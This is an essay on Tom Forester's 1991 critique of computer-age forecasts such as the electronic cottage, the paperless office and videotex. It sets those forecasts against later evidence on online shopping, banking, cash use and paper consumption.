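# Tom Forester's "Megatrends or Megamistakes?" and the forecasts of an information society

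## What was forecast for the computer age, and Forester's work before 1991

Tom Forester's *Megatrends or Megamistakes?* (1992) is an essay about what futurists, consultants and market researchers of the 1970s and 1980s expected computers to do to society, and how little of it had happened. Forester concluded that computers were only useful tools. A senior lecturer in computing at Griffith University in Queensland, Australia, he gave the essay as the opening address to a conference in Zurich on 18 November 1991. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties in the digital world, began printing it in its newsletter in December 1992.

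The essay's subtitle is "What Ever Happened to the Information Society?" Forecasters used "information society" to mean one whose economy and daily life revolve around producing and exchanging information, much as those of an industrial society revolve around making goods. Forester grouped several separate predictions under that heading, including the workerless factory, the paperless office, the cashless society, the electronic cottage and the leisure society. His opening paragraph gives no author or date for any of them. This omission matters because some of the forecasters claimed less than the slogans suggest, and they disagreed on several points.

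### The electronic cottage

Alvin Toffler was an American journalist who became one of the world's best-known futurists after his book *Future Shock* (1970). In *The Third Wave* (1980), he described history as three waves of change, brought by farming, industry and now electronics. Industry had moved work out of the home and into factories and offices. Toffler predicted that cheap computers and telecommunications would let it move back, and he called a home where people worked this way an "electronic cottage".

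Toffler based his case for working at home partly on interviews with managers. At a Western Electric plant in northern Illinois that made telephone switching gear, the manager of engineering thought that 600 to 700 of the 2,000 workers could already do their jobs at home. Toffler worked out a share of 35 to 50 percent for Hewlett-Packard's factory in Colorado Springs. The vice-president of a Canadian drug company put the share at 75 percent of a staff of 300. Toffler called these figures "guesstimates". They were guesses about what the equipment would permit, not plans to send anyone home.

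The other part of the case was the cost of travel. Olson (1983), in *Overview of Work-at-Home Trends in the United States*, defined telecommuting as the use of computers and communications in place of travel to a central workplace. According to the Gulbenkian Foundation (1995), the American academic Jack Nilles had proposed the idea in the early 1970s, just after the oil crisis shook the American economy. Nilles and his team studied 2,048 insurance employees in Los Angeles, who commuted an average of 21.4 miles a day, at a total cost of about $2.7 million a year in 1974 prices. They calculated that commuting by private car used at least 29 times as much energy as telecommuting. Toffler reasoned that because petrol was getting more expensive and telecommunications cheaper, telecommuting would eventually cost less than commuting, and work would start to move. He acknowledged, however, that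 Nilles's team had assumed the jobs would go to work centres near employees' homes. The figures therefore support shorter journeys at least as much as working at home.

Toffler predicted the electronic cottage tentatively. He wrote that millions "may soon" spend their time at home, and that office towers might stand half empty within his readers' lifetimes. He granted that many of the objections were sensible: children running about, no boss watching, the need for face-to-face contact, houses with no room for an office. At the end of the chapter he conceded that nobody could yet know whether the electronic cottage would become the norm. He gave one overall figure, as a condition. If as few as 10 to 20 percent of the workforce moved home over the next 20 to 30 years, he wrote, the economy, cities, families and politics would change almost beyond recognition. The forecast could therefore be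 tested between 2000 and 2010, well after Forester's address. Toffler was cautious in claiming that the move was plausible, but he made a very bold claim about its consequences and did not hedge it.

The people he quoted were more willing to name dates. Harvey Poppel of the consulting firm Booz Allen & Hamilton expected communications to be good enough by the 1990s to encourage widespread home working. A vice-president of the Continental Illinois bank, whose own experiment consisted of half a dozen workers with word processors, said in Time's *The Computer Moves In* that it was a matter of "when—not if" the electronic cottage would arrive.

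Nilles himself was more careful. In *Commentary*, a chapter in a 1980s volume on home workstations, he recalled that he had at first expected few people to telecommute from home, because they would miss the company of the office. Corporate trials changed his mind. Employers reported productivity gains of at least 20 percent and found that letting people work at home helped keep skilled staff. But the participants were all volunteers, and the longest trial had run for about eight months. Nilles estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 people were telecommuting outside formal company schemes, and he forecast steady growth.

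Forecasters also expected people to shop, bank and read the news at home through videotex, which sent pages of text over a telephone line to a screen. *Technology Could Transform*, a New York Times report (Reinhold, 1982), described a study for the US National Science Foundation that, in Reinhold's word, "speculates" about an American household of 1998 with videotex terminals throughout the house.

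### The paperless office

In a paperless office, electronic documents have replaced paper ones. Toffler wrote that 20,000 visitors to a word-processing convention in Chicago in June 1979 were looking at the start of what "some" called the paperless office. His main example was a demonstration office in Washington, where the consulting firm Micronet had combined equipment from seventeen manufacturers and banned paper. Staff microfilmed every document as it arrived and stored it for retrieval by computer.

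Toffler liked the idea. He wrote that printing out copies was a primitive use of the new machines and violated "their very spirit". But on the next page he called the picture of the office of the future too neat to be real, adding that "Reality is always messy." He noted disagreement over how long companies would still need a paper bill or receipt to confirm an electronic transaction. He did make one checkable prediction, that papermakers would do less well if the electronic cottage spread.

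### Naisbitt and Masuda

John Naisbitt, whose book gave Forester half of his title, was a former executive at IBM and Kodak who sold trend reports to large companies. His staff read more than 200 daily newspapers and tracked which subjects were gaining or losing space. Naisbitt (1982), in *Excerpts from Megatrends*, claimed that the information society had already arrived. He wrote that about 17 percent of Americans worked in information jobs in 1950, compared with more than 60 percent when he was writing.

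The second figure depends on whom one counts. Naisbitt counted teachers, clerks, secretaries, lawyers, bankers and managers along with programmers. A few years later, Nilles reported that experts generally agreed on a share of nearly half. Most of the occupations Naisbitt counted are much older than the computer, which he did not deny. He held that the information society began before the end of the 1950s and that computers and cable television had only hastened it. Forester would later present evidence that computers had changed daily life very little. That evidence therefore does not refute Naisbitt's central claim, but it does count against his further claim that the change would be as profound as the one from farming to industry.

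Naisbitt was sceptical of the electronic cottage. Interviewed in November 1982 for The Christian Science Monitor's *Megatrends*, he called the prospect of sitting at home and tapping out messages to the office "a very limited one", fine for emergencies "like Mondays". He said that people wanted to be with people, and that the more technology they had around them, the more they would look for excuses to meet, a need he called "high touch". Forester later gave much the same reason for the failure of home shopping.

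*Megatrends* had critics from the start. Eight years before the Zurich address, Goldman (1983) judged the book "conceptually indefensible and statistically unreliable" in a review for teachers, also titled *Megatrends* and subtitled "Megahype, Megabad".

Yoneji Masuda, a pioneer of computing in Japan who had helped write a national plan for an information society in 1972, offered the grandest vision. In *Yoneji Masuda on the Information Society*, an extract from his best-known book, Masuda (1980) argued that the computer would raise the output of knowledge, as earlier technological revolutions had raised the output of material goods. He expected a public computer network, the "information utility", to become central to the economy. People would produce information for themselves and pool it, and voluntary communities would replace business firms as the most important unit of society. He also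 expected a new spirit of self-discipline and harmony with nature.

Masuda called this future "Computopia", from "computer" and "utopia". Duff and Ito (2020), in *Computopia Revisited*, defend it as a feasible model that governments should still pursue. The forecast is hard to judge because the extract contains no quantities or dates. People share information freely online, and business firms remain dominant, but neither fact is strong evidence of whether the forecast was right.

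### Jobs and the 22-hour week

Two of the most striking predictions in the essay concern work, and both rest here on Forester's retelling, because he does not identify the origin of either. He recalls a report by Siemens, the German electronics company, that "allegedly" predicted that 40 per cent of office jobs would soon disappear, but he gives no title, author or year. He also recalls a US Senate committee report on the social implications of a 22-hour working week by 1985 and retirement at 38. As he describes it, the committee discussed what a 22-hour week would mean, which is weaker than forecasting one. A few paragraphs later he mentions the 22 hours that "someone predicted in 1967", and cites a publication from 1989.

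Toffler and Naisbitt, the two best-known futurists on Forester's list, did not predict mass unemployment. Toffler pointed out that economists and trade unionists had forecast it around 1960, when automation first arrived, and that employment had then grown. He cited a seven-country comparison for 1963 to 1973 in which Japan had invested most heavily in new technology and also added jobs fastest, while Britain had invested least in machinery and lost the most jobs. He wrote that "nobody knows" where the jobs of the future would come from. Naisbitt expected a labour shortage, probably within five years. The forecasts Forester gathers under one heading therefore include a collapse in office work, a life of leisure and a shortage of workers, which could not all have come true.

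### An earlier critic

Langdon Winner, a political theorist at the University of California at Santa Cruz, attacked this literature as a whole before Forester did. In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, Winner (1984) defined "mythinformation" as the "almost religious conviction" that the spread of computers and electronic information would automatically make a better world. He identified four assumptions behind it: that people are short of information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information makes a society more democratic and more equal.

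Winner disputed each step of this argument. He argued that more information does little for people who lack the skills to use it, just as more libraries do little for people who cannot read well. Well-informed people are often still powerless. Democracy depends on people's willingness to meet, argue and act together, and American voting had declined during the decades when television brought the news into every home. He also rejected the idea of the personal computer as an equaliser, arguing that owning one no more made a citizen a match for the National Security Agency than owning a hang glider made someone a match for the US Air Force.

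Forester's main point in 1991 would be that computers had spread slowly and changed little, whereas Winner assumed that they would spread and feared the result. He thought large corporations, public bureaucracies and intelligence agencies were best placed to use them, so any computer revolution would probably be conservative. He also worried that the electronic cottage might work, because employees who never met could not discover a shared grievance and act on it. Winner forecast that most new jobs would be poorly paid service work for janitors, hospital orderlies and fast-food staff.

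### Forester's books

Forester had been publishing on the computer revolution for more than a decade before he criticized it in Zurich. His anthology *The Microelectronics Revolution* came out in 1980, the same year as *The Third Wave*. He followed it with a second anthology of nearly 700 pages, *The Information Technology Revolution* (1985), and then with a book he wrote himself, *High-Tech Society* (1987), subtitled "The Story of the Information Technology Revolution". In 1988 he published an article called "The myth of the electronic cottage". Going by the titles alone, a reader would think he was an enthusiast who lost faith around 1987.

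The contents of the 1985 anthology cast doubt on that story. Forester repeatedly set a hopeful chapter beside a sceptical one. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck wrote on Japan's "fifth generation" project to build intelligent computers, and the next chapter was "The myths of artificial intelligence" by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and a critic of his own field. William Renfro's "Second thoughts on moving the office home" followed Nilles's chapter on working from home. A chapter by Vincent Giuliano, one of the consultants Toffler had quoted on the electronic office, came before "The automated office: myth versus reality". On employment, "Automation is good for us" was next to "Job losses now, maybe some later". Masuda's "Computopia" came near the end, but Forester ended the book with Michael Marien's "Some questions for the information society".

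The table of contents shows that Forester knew the main objections in 1985, six years before Zurich, and thought them worth reading. It doesn't show what he himself believed, since an editor may print views he doesn't share.

Snyder (1990), in *Book Review- High-Tech Society*, called Forester's *High-Tech Society* balanced. Much of the book explained how the technology worked, from the making of microchips to fibre optics and videotex, and Forester also discussed the outlook for the factory of the future and the electronic office. By Snyder's account, he doubted that service industries would go on creating jobs as they had in the previous ten years. He listed computer crime and the invasion of privacy among the key problems of a high-tech society, and he raised both again in the 1991 address. Forester also wanted the United States to turn back from services towards manufacturing, which suggests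 he did not believe that an information economy had made industry obsolete. Naisbitt, by contrast, had said that reindustrialising such an economy made no sense.

Forester told the Zurich audience that he had worked at home full-time for seven years while bringing up a young family, and had experienced most of the problems other home workers reported, including loneliness, stress and an inability to separate work from leisure. He had also followed five other home workers in Britain, only one of whom kept working at home in the long term. Six people is a very small sample, but the interviews behind Toffler's chapter were mostly about people who had not yet tried home working.

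By the end of the decade, the publisher was using the sceptical chapters as the selling point. It promoted Forester's next anthology, *Computers in the human context* (1989), by promising that contributors would "debunk" artificial intelligence, the electronic cottage, teledemocracy (voting and debating by computer) and post-industrial society. It also put the world's yearly spending on computer and communications equipment at more than $300 billion and said much of that money was wasted. The publisher's wording may be blunter than Forester's own, but the targets are largely the same as in his Zurich address two years later.

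The doubts were old, but the balance had clearly shifted toward them since 1985. One likely reason is that results had started to come in. The 1985 anthology had included a chapter by Martin Mayer called "The videotex revolution". In 1986 the newspaper company Knight-Ridder closed Viewtron, its videotex service in Florida, after losing $50 million on it, and in 1988 Chemical Bank of New York shut down Pronto, its home-banking service.

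## The essay of 1991 and its explanation of failed forecasts

The journal *The Information Society* published Forester's Zurich speech in 1992 (volume 8, issue 3). According to a predictions database at Elon University, it also appeared in the 1997 anthology *Computers, Ethics, and Society*. The database lists Forester as a predictor because he wrote that the world had plenty of information technology and now needed "intelligence technology" to make sense of it all.

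Forester's thesis was that "society has not changed very much". Computers had entered many parts of life without transforming them, and had proved to be "useful tools - no more, no less". He rejected the gloomy forecasts along with the hopeful ones. He argued that computers had not put millions out of work, mainly because companies had found them slower and messier to introduce than anyone expected. He took much of his evidence from newspapers and magazines, and some of the numbers that reached him differed from the original figures.

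### Working hours

Forester first challenged the forecast of a leisure society with a 22-hour working week. He reported that the average American's leisure time had shrunk by 37 percent between 1973 and 1989, while the working week, including travel, had grown from under 41 hours to nearly 47.

His source was a 1989 article in Time, "How America Has Run Out of Time", which traces the 22 hours to testimony before a Senate subcommittee in 1967. Witnesses said that by 1985 people could be working 22 hours a week, or working 27 weeks a year, or retiring at 38, as alternative ways of taking the same gain. Forester joined the first and the last with "and", which made the forecast sound more far-fetched than it was. Others did go nearly that far. *The Dream Machine*, a history of computing quoted in *The Promise of Technology* (2022), reports that a General Motors spokesman told the BBC in 1966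 that by about 1990 people would start work at 25, retire at about 50 and work half as much in between.

The figures for what actually happened came from a Louis Harris telephone poll of 1,500 adults about leisure and the arts. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New poll shows leisure time shrinking*, the 41 and 47 hours covered jobs and household duties together, and the second figure was for 1987. Burtless (1999), in *Squeezed for Time?*, adds that the question also included time at school. Time magazine relabelled the total as the "average workweek, including commuting", and Forester repeated the label. The 37 percent is also doubtful for the period he gives. Adweek reports that Harris polls from 1989 on put weekly leisure at 19 or 20 hours, compared with 26.2 in 1973 and 16.6 in 1987, so the fall by 1989 was about a quarter.

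A bigger problem is that people are bad at estimating how they spend a week, so researchers who want better figures ask them to keep diaries. Aguiar and Hurst (2006), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, linked five American diary surveys taken between 1965 and 2003 and found that leisure had risen by 7.9 hours a week for men and 6.0 for women, after adjusting for changes in the population. Men did less paid work, while women did about five hours more but cut their housework by about eleven. The published version, Aguiar and Hurst (2007), gives ranges of roughly 6 to 9 hours for men and 4 to 8 for women, depending on the definition of leisure. In the 1965 diaries, paid and unpaid work totalled 61 hours a week for the average man and 54 for the average woman. Harris's respondents reported 40.6 hours in 1973 for much the same list of duties, so many of them probably left out a good part of their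 housework.

The diaries have problems too. The sociologist John Robinson used them to show that free time rose by 4.8 hours a week between 1965 and 1985, which covers most of Forester's period. Burtless could not reconcile this with the government's monthly interviews of about 50,000 households, which showed working-age adults spending more time in jobs. The two would agree only if people's overstatement of their working hours had grown from under 2 hours a week to over 8, which he found implausible. Leete-Guy and Schor also support Forester. In *The Great American Time Squeeze*, they calculated that employed Americans were working about 140 hours a year more than in 1969, counting work at home.

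The disagreement is partly about whom to count. Burtless found that between 1968 and 1998 average paid work rose from 28 to 32 hours a week for people aged 25 to 54, because many more women had jobs, while it fell for people over 54. An employed mother could easily have lost free time while the average adult gained some. Forester's claim about "the average US citizen" is therefore probably wrong, although many people in his audience may have recognised themselves in it. His larger point still holds, because a gain of six to eight hours over nearly forty years is far short of a 22-hour week by 1985.

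### Paper

Forester called the paperless office one of the funniest predictions of all. He said that American paper consumption had grown by 320 percent in 30 years, while GDP had grown by 280 percent. He also said that Americans had used about 4 trillion pages in the previous year, up from 2.5 trillion in 1986.

These numbers come from Tenner (1988), in *The Paradoxical Proliferation of Paper*, and they need correcting. Tenner gives 6.83 million tons of writing and printing paper for 1959 and 21.99 million for 1986, which is 3.2 times as much, or an increase of about 220 percent. If his 280 percent for the economy also treats the ratio as the increase, paper still outgrew the economy, but otherwise it lagged behind. Tenner wrote that printed material "may rise" to 4 trillion pages by 1990, and Forester reported this projection as a measurement.

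The forecast of a paperless office still fails, because paper use tripled on either reading. Forester offers only a thin explanation, that the most successful office machines, the photocopier and the fax, consumed paper and that electronic mail had been slow to catch on. Tenner gives a fuller explanation. Forecasters had treated information as a fixed quantity that would move from paper to disk, but computers captured so much new information that printing even a small fraction of it meant more pages. People also had sensible reasons to print. They read 20 to 30 percent more slowly on the screens of the time, a power surge could wipe out a file, and the law usually required a paper document. Finally, cheap copying changed what people expected. When Xerox launched its first dry photocopier in 1959, a leading consulting company estimated that the whole country would need no more than 5,000.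 Office workers then discovered they could send a document to everyone, and soon everyone expected a copy.

### The home

Forester wrote that about 10 percent of the workforce in the United States and Europe worked from home full-time, "just as they have always done", and that very few of them were telecommuters. He cited Olson, who had studied the subject for most of a decade and had concluded by 1989 that telecommuting was "not a significant phenomenon". Forester thought it was rare because most houses had no room for an office, not many jobs could be done at home, and employers did not know how to manage people they couldn't see. He gave most weight to the psychological strain of working at home, which he had felt himself.

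The evidence on videotex is the strongest in the essay because it consists largely of customer counts. Forecasters predicted in 1980 that 5 percent of American households would have videotex by 1985, but in 1991 fewer than 1 percent used it. Tenner estimated that all American services combined had about 750,000 subscribers, in a country of some 90 million households, which is consistent with that figure. Viewtron signed up only 5,000 customers before it closed and lost $50 million, or $10,000 per customer. The two most successful American home-banking services claimed 15,000 and 21,000 users, and a German bank claimed the world record with 50,000.

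Forester thought home banking had failed because it could not dispense cash and because most people did too little banking to justify the charges. Home shopping had practical faults, including confusing instructions, awkward payment, uncertain delivery times and a poor choice of goods. It also took away the trip to the shops, which many people enjoyed. Voting and debating by computer had done no better, and one study of 13 American experiments found only a marginal effect on political participation.

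Forester concluded from these failures that home life "remains basically the same", a much wider claim for which he offered no measure. He acknowledged that people worldwide had bought 200 million video recorders, and later in the address he complained that the average American household had the television on for more than seven hours a day. He had shown that particular forecasts failed, but homes might still have changed in ways nobody had forecast.

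### Schnaars and Brody

Forester took most of his explanation from two earlier critics. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor at the City University of New York, had published *Megamistakes* in 1989, which gave Forester the other half of his title. Schnaars checked how dozens of old forecasts had turned out. One came from 27 leading scientists whom the company TRW consulted in 1966. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Megamistakes* (1989), they expected a nuclear power plant on the moon in 1980 and robot soldiers doing most of the fighting by 1990.

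According to Forester, Schnaars blamed the failed forecasts on "technological wonder", meaning that forecasters were so taken with a technology that they overestimated what it could do and how much people wanted it. They also assumed that existing rates of innovation and adoption would continue. Forester says the best of the forecasts had a success rate of about 15 percent. Reviewers of Schnaars's book gave higher figures for the forecasts as a whole. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* gives about 20 percent, and Management Today's *Back to the future again* (1989) says that less than a quarter of predicted growth markets appeared. All of these figures are dismal, but 15 percent looks too low to be the best result.

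More importantly, Forester left out the one exception Schnaars made to his rule, which was computers. In a passage reproduced in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, Schnaars calls computing the only industry in which "such dazzling predictions" had consistently come true, at least until a slowdown in the mid-1980s. His example is John Mauchly, a computing pioneer who said in 1962 that businessmen would carry personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s. Schnaars thought portable and laptop machines had come close enough to make this prediction amazingly accurate. He argued that technical change in computing kept cutting prices and improving performance for decades, while in most industries it pushed firms in different directions.

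Later work supports the same conclusion. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The experts judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, and 50 percent or fewer in every other field. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, warns that such scores are hard to interpret because many of the forecasts were vague and nobody recorded what other experts of 1967 would have said.

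This is awkward for an essay about computers that relies on Schnaars, but it doesn't refute the essay. Schnaars's exception covers the power, price and sales of computers. One of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list is "Pervasive business use of computers", which doesn't cover whether computers would change business. Forester was writing about social effects, and about consumer products such as videotex, which Schnaars also counted as a failure. A forecaster could correctly predict that computers would be everywhere but misjudge what people would do with them. Still, anyone who knew only Forester's summary would have thought that forecasts about computers had the worst record, although Schnaars judged it the best.

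Whether a forecast counts as a failure also depends on its purpose. Schnaars pointed out that microwave ovens and video recorders went on sale shortly after the Second World War and took more than twenty years to find a mass market. *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes* (2014) argues from such cases that many of the forecasts he counted as failures were wrong mainly about timing. An error of twenty years can ruin a company that has built a factory, but it matters much less to someone describing the long-term future of society. Forester judged long-term social forecasts by the standard that suits a company, and did so only about a decade after most of them were made. Management Today's reviewer had raised a similar objection in 1989, and listed teleshopping among the dismissed ideas that might yet have a future.

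The second critic was the technology writer Herb Brody, who argued in *Great expectations* (1993) that most predictions about technology turn out wrong and that many companies lose money as a result. He compared market-research forecasts with later sales of products ranging from robots to CD-ROMs. According to Forester, he found that almost all the forecasts were grossly exaggerated, sometimes by a factor of hundreds. The main cause was that researchers got their information from inventors and vendors, who had an interest in high forecasts.

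Brody also argued that old technologies usually had many useful years left, and that consumers would not give up familiar products for a marginal improvement. He said forecasters mistook trends in what was technically possible for forecasts of what would sell, neglected developments in related fields, and badly underestimated how long new products take to spread. His examples of overhyped products included gallium arsenide, a rival to silicon for making chips. Forecasters had expected it to succeed in computing. According to MIT Technology Review's *Great expectations*, it was too expensive for that market, which was used to falling prices, but it later became a key material in mobile phone chips.

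### The human factor

In the second half of the address, Forester added his own explanation, that forecasters had overestimated technology's influence and paid too little attention to what people need and can do. He called this neglected element the human factor. It includes the home worker's loneliness, the shopper's wish to bump into friends, and the manager's failure to learn to use an expensive system properly.

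The idea was less new than Forester made it sound. Naisbitt had said in 1982 that people surrounded by technology would look for more human company, and Schnaars cited this idea, which Naisbitt called "high touch", to explain why AT&T's picture telephone had flopped. Forester applied the idea more broadly, using one cause to explain failures in the factory, the office and the home.

That breadth is also a weakness. Once a product has failed, it is easy to say that it did not meet a human need, but hard to test that explanation without separating need from price and quality. Office-equipment makers expected a fax boom in 1968, but according to Schnaars, in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, the machines cost too much and handled about ten sheets a day. In 1987, after prices had dropped and speeds had risen, sales reached nearly 300,000, though human nature had presumably stayed the same. Minitel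 is even harder for Forester to explain. By his own figures the French were using about 2.5 million terminals while Americans ignored videotex, and it seems unlikely that French families had such different needs. Schnaars's explanation was that France had heavily subsidised the technology.

The human factor better explains the failed forecasts for telecommuting and the picture telephone. Telecommuters complained about the work itself even when the equipment functioned. Schnaars accepted that the picture telephone was expensive, but he thought people had little wish to see each other during an ordinary call.

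### The problems nobody forecast

Forester spent the second half of the address on problems he said the pundits had missed, beginning with the unreliability of computers. A mechanical device often fails partly and remains usable, but a computer system fails completely. Software had also become so complex that its makers did not always understand it. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, had killed at least two people with overdoses. Bank of America abandoned a $20 million system after spending five years and another $60 million trying to make it work.

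Computers were also insecure. Hackers had broken into military and financial networks, and viruses had infected thousands of systems. In 1987 a squirrel in Connecticut caused a short circuit that stopped the NASDAQ share-quotation service for 82 minutes. Privacy suffered because records of phone calls, payments and flights could be combined to reveal a person's friends, spending and movements. There was also too much to read. Forester counted at least 40,000 scientific journals publishing more than a million papers a year, and he described managers who put off decisions by asking for another report.

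The list is impressive for 1991, but "unexpected" is too strong a word for the problems on it. Forester supports his point about privacy with a book published in 1983. Winner had warned in 1984 that intelligence agencies would be among the main beneficiaries of computers, and Toffler had popularised the phrase "information overload" in 1970. Forester's own *High-Tech Society* had covered computer crime and privacy four years before Zurich. The complaint is fairer when applied to the market researchers, who were paid to estimate sales.

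Forester also made his own forecast in the essay, and it has the faults he had just described. He said that unless more was done to stop people copying software, there would probably be "a sharp decline in software production" and prices would go on rising. He put the scale of the problem at $10 to $12 billion a year in the United States alone, based on figures from the software producers' own lobby, the kind of source Brody had warned about.

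Forester closed by urging people to decide first what they want from life, such as a decent home, a satisfying family life, a clean environment and an interesting job, and then to direct technology towards those ends. He hoped that schools would teach children that they had a choice and need not rush into a high-tech future that nobody had thought through. This appeal does not depend on the forecasts having failed, and it would be more urgent if they had come true. It also fits poorly with his thesis. He began by telling his audience that for most people life went on "in much the same old way", but in the closing pages he said that computers had made banking and hospital care less human and had speeded up the pace of life.

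## Paper, home working, shopping and money since 1992

On 6 August 1991, about three months before Forester spoke in Zurich, Tim Berners-Lee, a British programmer at CERN, the European physics laboratory, announced the World Wide Web to a public online discussion group. The Web let anyone with an internet connection open pages stored on other people's computers by clicking links. Forester never mentions the Web or the internet in his address. The closest he comes is a remark that viruses had damaged academic and government networks.

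The omission is understandable, because in 1991 the main American internet backbone, which the government paid for, still barred ordinary commercial traffic, so nobody could have run a shop over it. It still matters for the argument, because several of the failures the essay describes were failures of videotex, and Forester attributed them largely to what people want and need. Within a few years the Web was offering many of the same services to much the same people, so it is a rough test of that explanation.

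### Home shopping

Forester had blamed the failure of Viewtron and its rivals, Gateway in California and Keyfax in Chicago, on practical problems with instructions, payment, delivery and choice, and on the fact that people enjoyed going to the shops.

The lack of choice was the problem the Web solved most completely. A videotex company ran its own central computer and decided which retailers appeared on it. On the Web any retailer could put up its own pages, and an online shop could list far more than a physical one because it needed no shelves. Amazon opened in 1995 as a bookseller advertising a million titles, several times what the largest bookshops stocked. The instructions also became simpler as browsers that could show pictures spread from 1993 onwards, because shoppers could click on what they wanted.

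Payment took more work. In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made the leading browser, added encryption so that strangers could not read a card number as it crossed the network. The Web could not deliver goods, so retailers spent heavily on warehouses and vans. Amazon began offering Americans unlimited two-day delivery for a yearly fee only in 2005.

Forester left cost out of his list for shopping, although he raised it against videotex information services. Viewtron's first customers needed a special terminal costing several hundred dollars. By the late 1990s many households already owned a computer for other reasons, and browsing an online shop cost little or nothing extra. Forester also observed that most consumers would not pay for "mere information". He was right, and most Web companies stopped charging for information and sold advertising instead.

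Even so, online shopping grew slowly at first. FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), a table of official American figures, starts at 0.6 percent in the last quarter of 1999 and reaches only 1.8 percent by the third quarter of 2003. A sceptic could still have repeated Forester's verdict almost word for word that year.

The sceptic would have been wrong about online shopping. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) puts US online sales in the second quarter of 2026 at $340.2 billion, or 17.1 percent of the $1,986.5 billion in total retail sales. Online sales were 12.2 percent higher than a year earlier, while all retail sales were up 6.7 percent. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) gives an online share of nearly 18 percent for the third quarter. The Census Bureau revised its estimates between the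 two releases, so part of the increase between the quarters may come from the revision.

That leaves the pleasure of going out, which the Web plainly did not abolish. About 82 percent of retail spending still happens offline, but sociability accounts for only part of it, and the sales figures cannot show how much. The total includes cars and petrol, and people also go to shops because they need something today or want to try it on. The figures do show that people can enjoy the shops and still order a great deal from home. Forester treated the two as rivals, but most households came to do both.

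The videotex forecasters were also wrong. They had expected 5 percent of American households to be connected by 1985. Official surveys found 18 percent on the internet in 1997, so the share probably passed 5 percent around the middle of the decade, about ten years later than forecast and on a different technology.

### Banking and cash

Home banking also became common after failing at first. Forester had blamed the failure on customers' inability to get cash at home and on fees that most of them did too little banking to justify. American banks began offering accounts over the Web around 1995. In a 2025 poll for the American Bankers Association, about three quarters of customers said they mainly managed their accounts through a phone app or a computer, and roughly one in ten mainly visited a branch. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that about two thirds of people aged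 16 to 74 used online banking in 2024.

The charges seem to have been the main obstacle. A bank saves money whenever a customer stays away from the branch, so once customers owned the equipment, banks had good reason to offer the service free. The price was probably part of the reason people did as little banking as Forester observed, since someone who pays by the month or the minute does not check a balance while waiting for a bus.

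The objection about cash is still true, since no phone dispenses banknotes, but it matters less because people need fewer of them. In the Federal Reserve's diary surveys, in which Americans record their payments, cash fell from 31 percent of payments in 2016 to 14 percent in 2024.

Yet the amount of cash in existence has gone up. The value of dollar notes and coins in circulation rose from under $300 billion at the end of 1991, a little over 4 percent of American GDP, to about $2.3 trillion, or roughly 8 percent, at the end of 2024. This total can grow even if people pay with cash less often, because "in circulation" only means outside the central bank. A $100 bill that has sat in a drawer in Buenos Aires for ten years still counts. People hold large sums in cash as savings, much of it abroad, and $100 bills make up most of the value.

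Forester argued that the cashless society had not arrived because the number of banknotes in circulation showed no sign of diminishing and, in Australia, was rising in line with GDP. In surveys by Australia's central bank, cash fell from 69 percent of payments in 2007 to 13 percent in 2022, while the value of Australian notes grew to about A$100 billion. Forester was right in 1991, when people did pay for most everyday things in cash, but the measure he used would not have revealed a change in how they paid.

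In a smaller example, Forester mentioned that New Zealand had recently abandoned EFT-POS, the system for paying by bank card at the till. New Zealanders later became some of its heaviest users in the world. However, no country has eliminated cash entirely.

### Paper

The Institute for the Future's *The Electronic Piñata* (1992) gave a rival explanation for all the paper in offices eleven months after the Zurich address. Its author, Paul Saffo, was a forecaster at the institute, a research group in California. Saffo did not mention Forester, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. According to Gibson's *Paper Revolutions* (2019), Saffo had already set out the core of the idea in the magazine *Personal Computing* in 1987, before Forester spoke.

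Saffo noted that paper had always both stored information and displayed it. Storage had been its main use, since even a favourite book spends most of its life shut on a shelf. From the mid-1980s, cheap disks began to take over storage. People printed a document when they wanted to read it, then threw the copy away and kept the file. Paper use could therefore rise even as people relied on paper less for storage.

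He compared the information industry to a piñata, a hollow party figure with a thin paper shell. He imagined it as a growing sphere, with paper as the surface and electronic information as the volume inside. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight. So paper could boom, and everyone would notice, while its share of all information shrank. His example was *The Wall Street Journal*. Its journalists wrote and edited it on screens, and the company sent it by satellite to its printing plants, which printed it only a few hours before delivery.

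Forester's evidence seems to point the other way. He cited an IBM estimate that 95 percent of the information in businesses was still on paper, and a suggestion in *Business Week* that computers held only 1 percent of all the information in the world. Both men could be right, because Forester was describing the information that had already accumulated and Saffo was describing where new documents were going. The 1 percent figure was a fair description of the past, but the digital share of the world's stored information rose sharply over the next fifteen years. In 2011 Martin Hilbert and Priscila López published estimates in *Science* that put it at about 3 percent in 1993, 25 percent in 2000 and 94 percent in 2007. Most of the rest was videotape, not paper.

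Saffo's piñata comparison is flawed too, because the surface of a growing sphere never shrinks. It explains why paper use rose but not why it would ever fall. To explain a fall, he pointed to what he called holes in the surface, where paper had dropped out of the process altogether. Large companies were exchanging invoices directly between their computers, and physicists and chemists had followed the "cold fusion" controversy hour by hour through e-mail. He noted that the internet, which carried that e-mail, was growing by 50 percent a year. He expected the holes to spread and join up, and thought a paperless world was about 30 years away.

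Forester was right at first. Office paper use kept rising through the 1990s, though not for the reason he had given. He had partly blamed the slow spread of e-mail, but e-mail then spread very fast, and people printed it. *The paperless office* (Healey, 2002) reported a study by Richard Harper and Abigail Sellen indicating that e-mail was increasing paper use.

Paper use began to fall at about the same time. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that Americans threw away around 7.4 million tons of office paper in 2000 and 5.3 million in 2010. Forester had noted that the post was still growing in most industrial countries. In the United States, first-class mail grew until 2001, when it reached about 104 billion items, then fell to about 44 billion by 2024. By then North American mills were selling less than half as much uncoated printing paper, the kind used in copiers, as they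 had around 2000.

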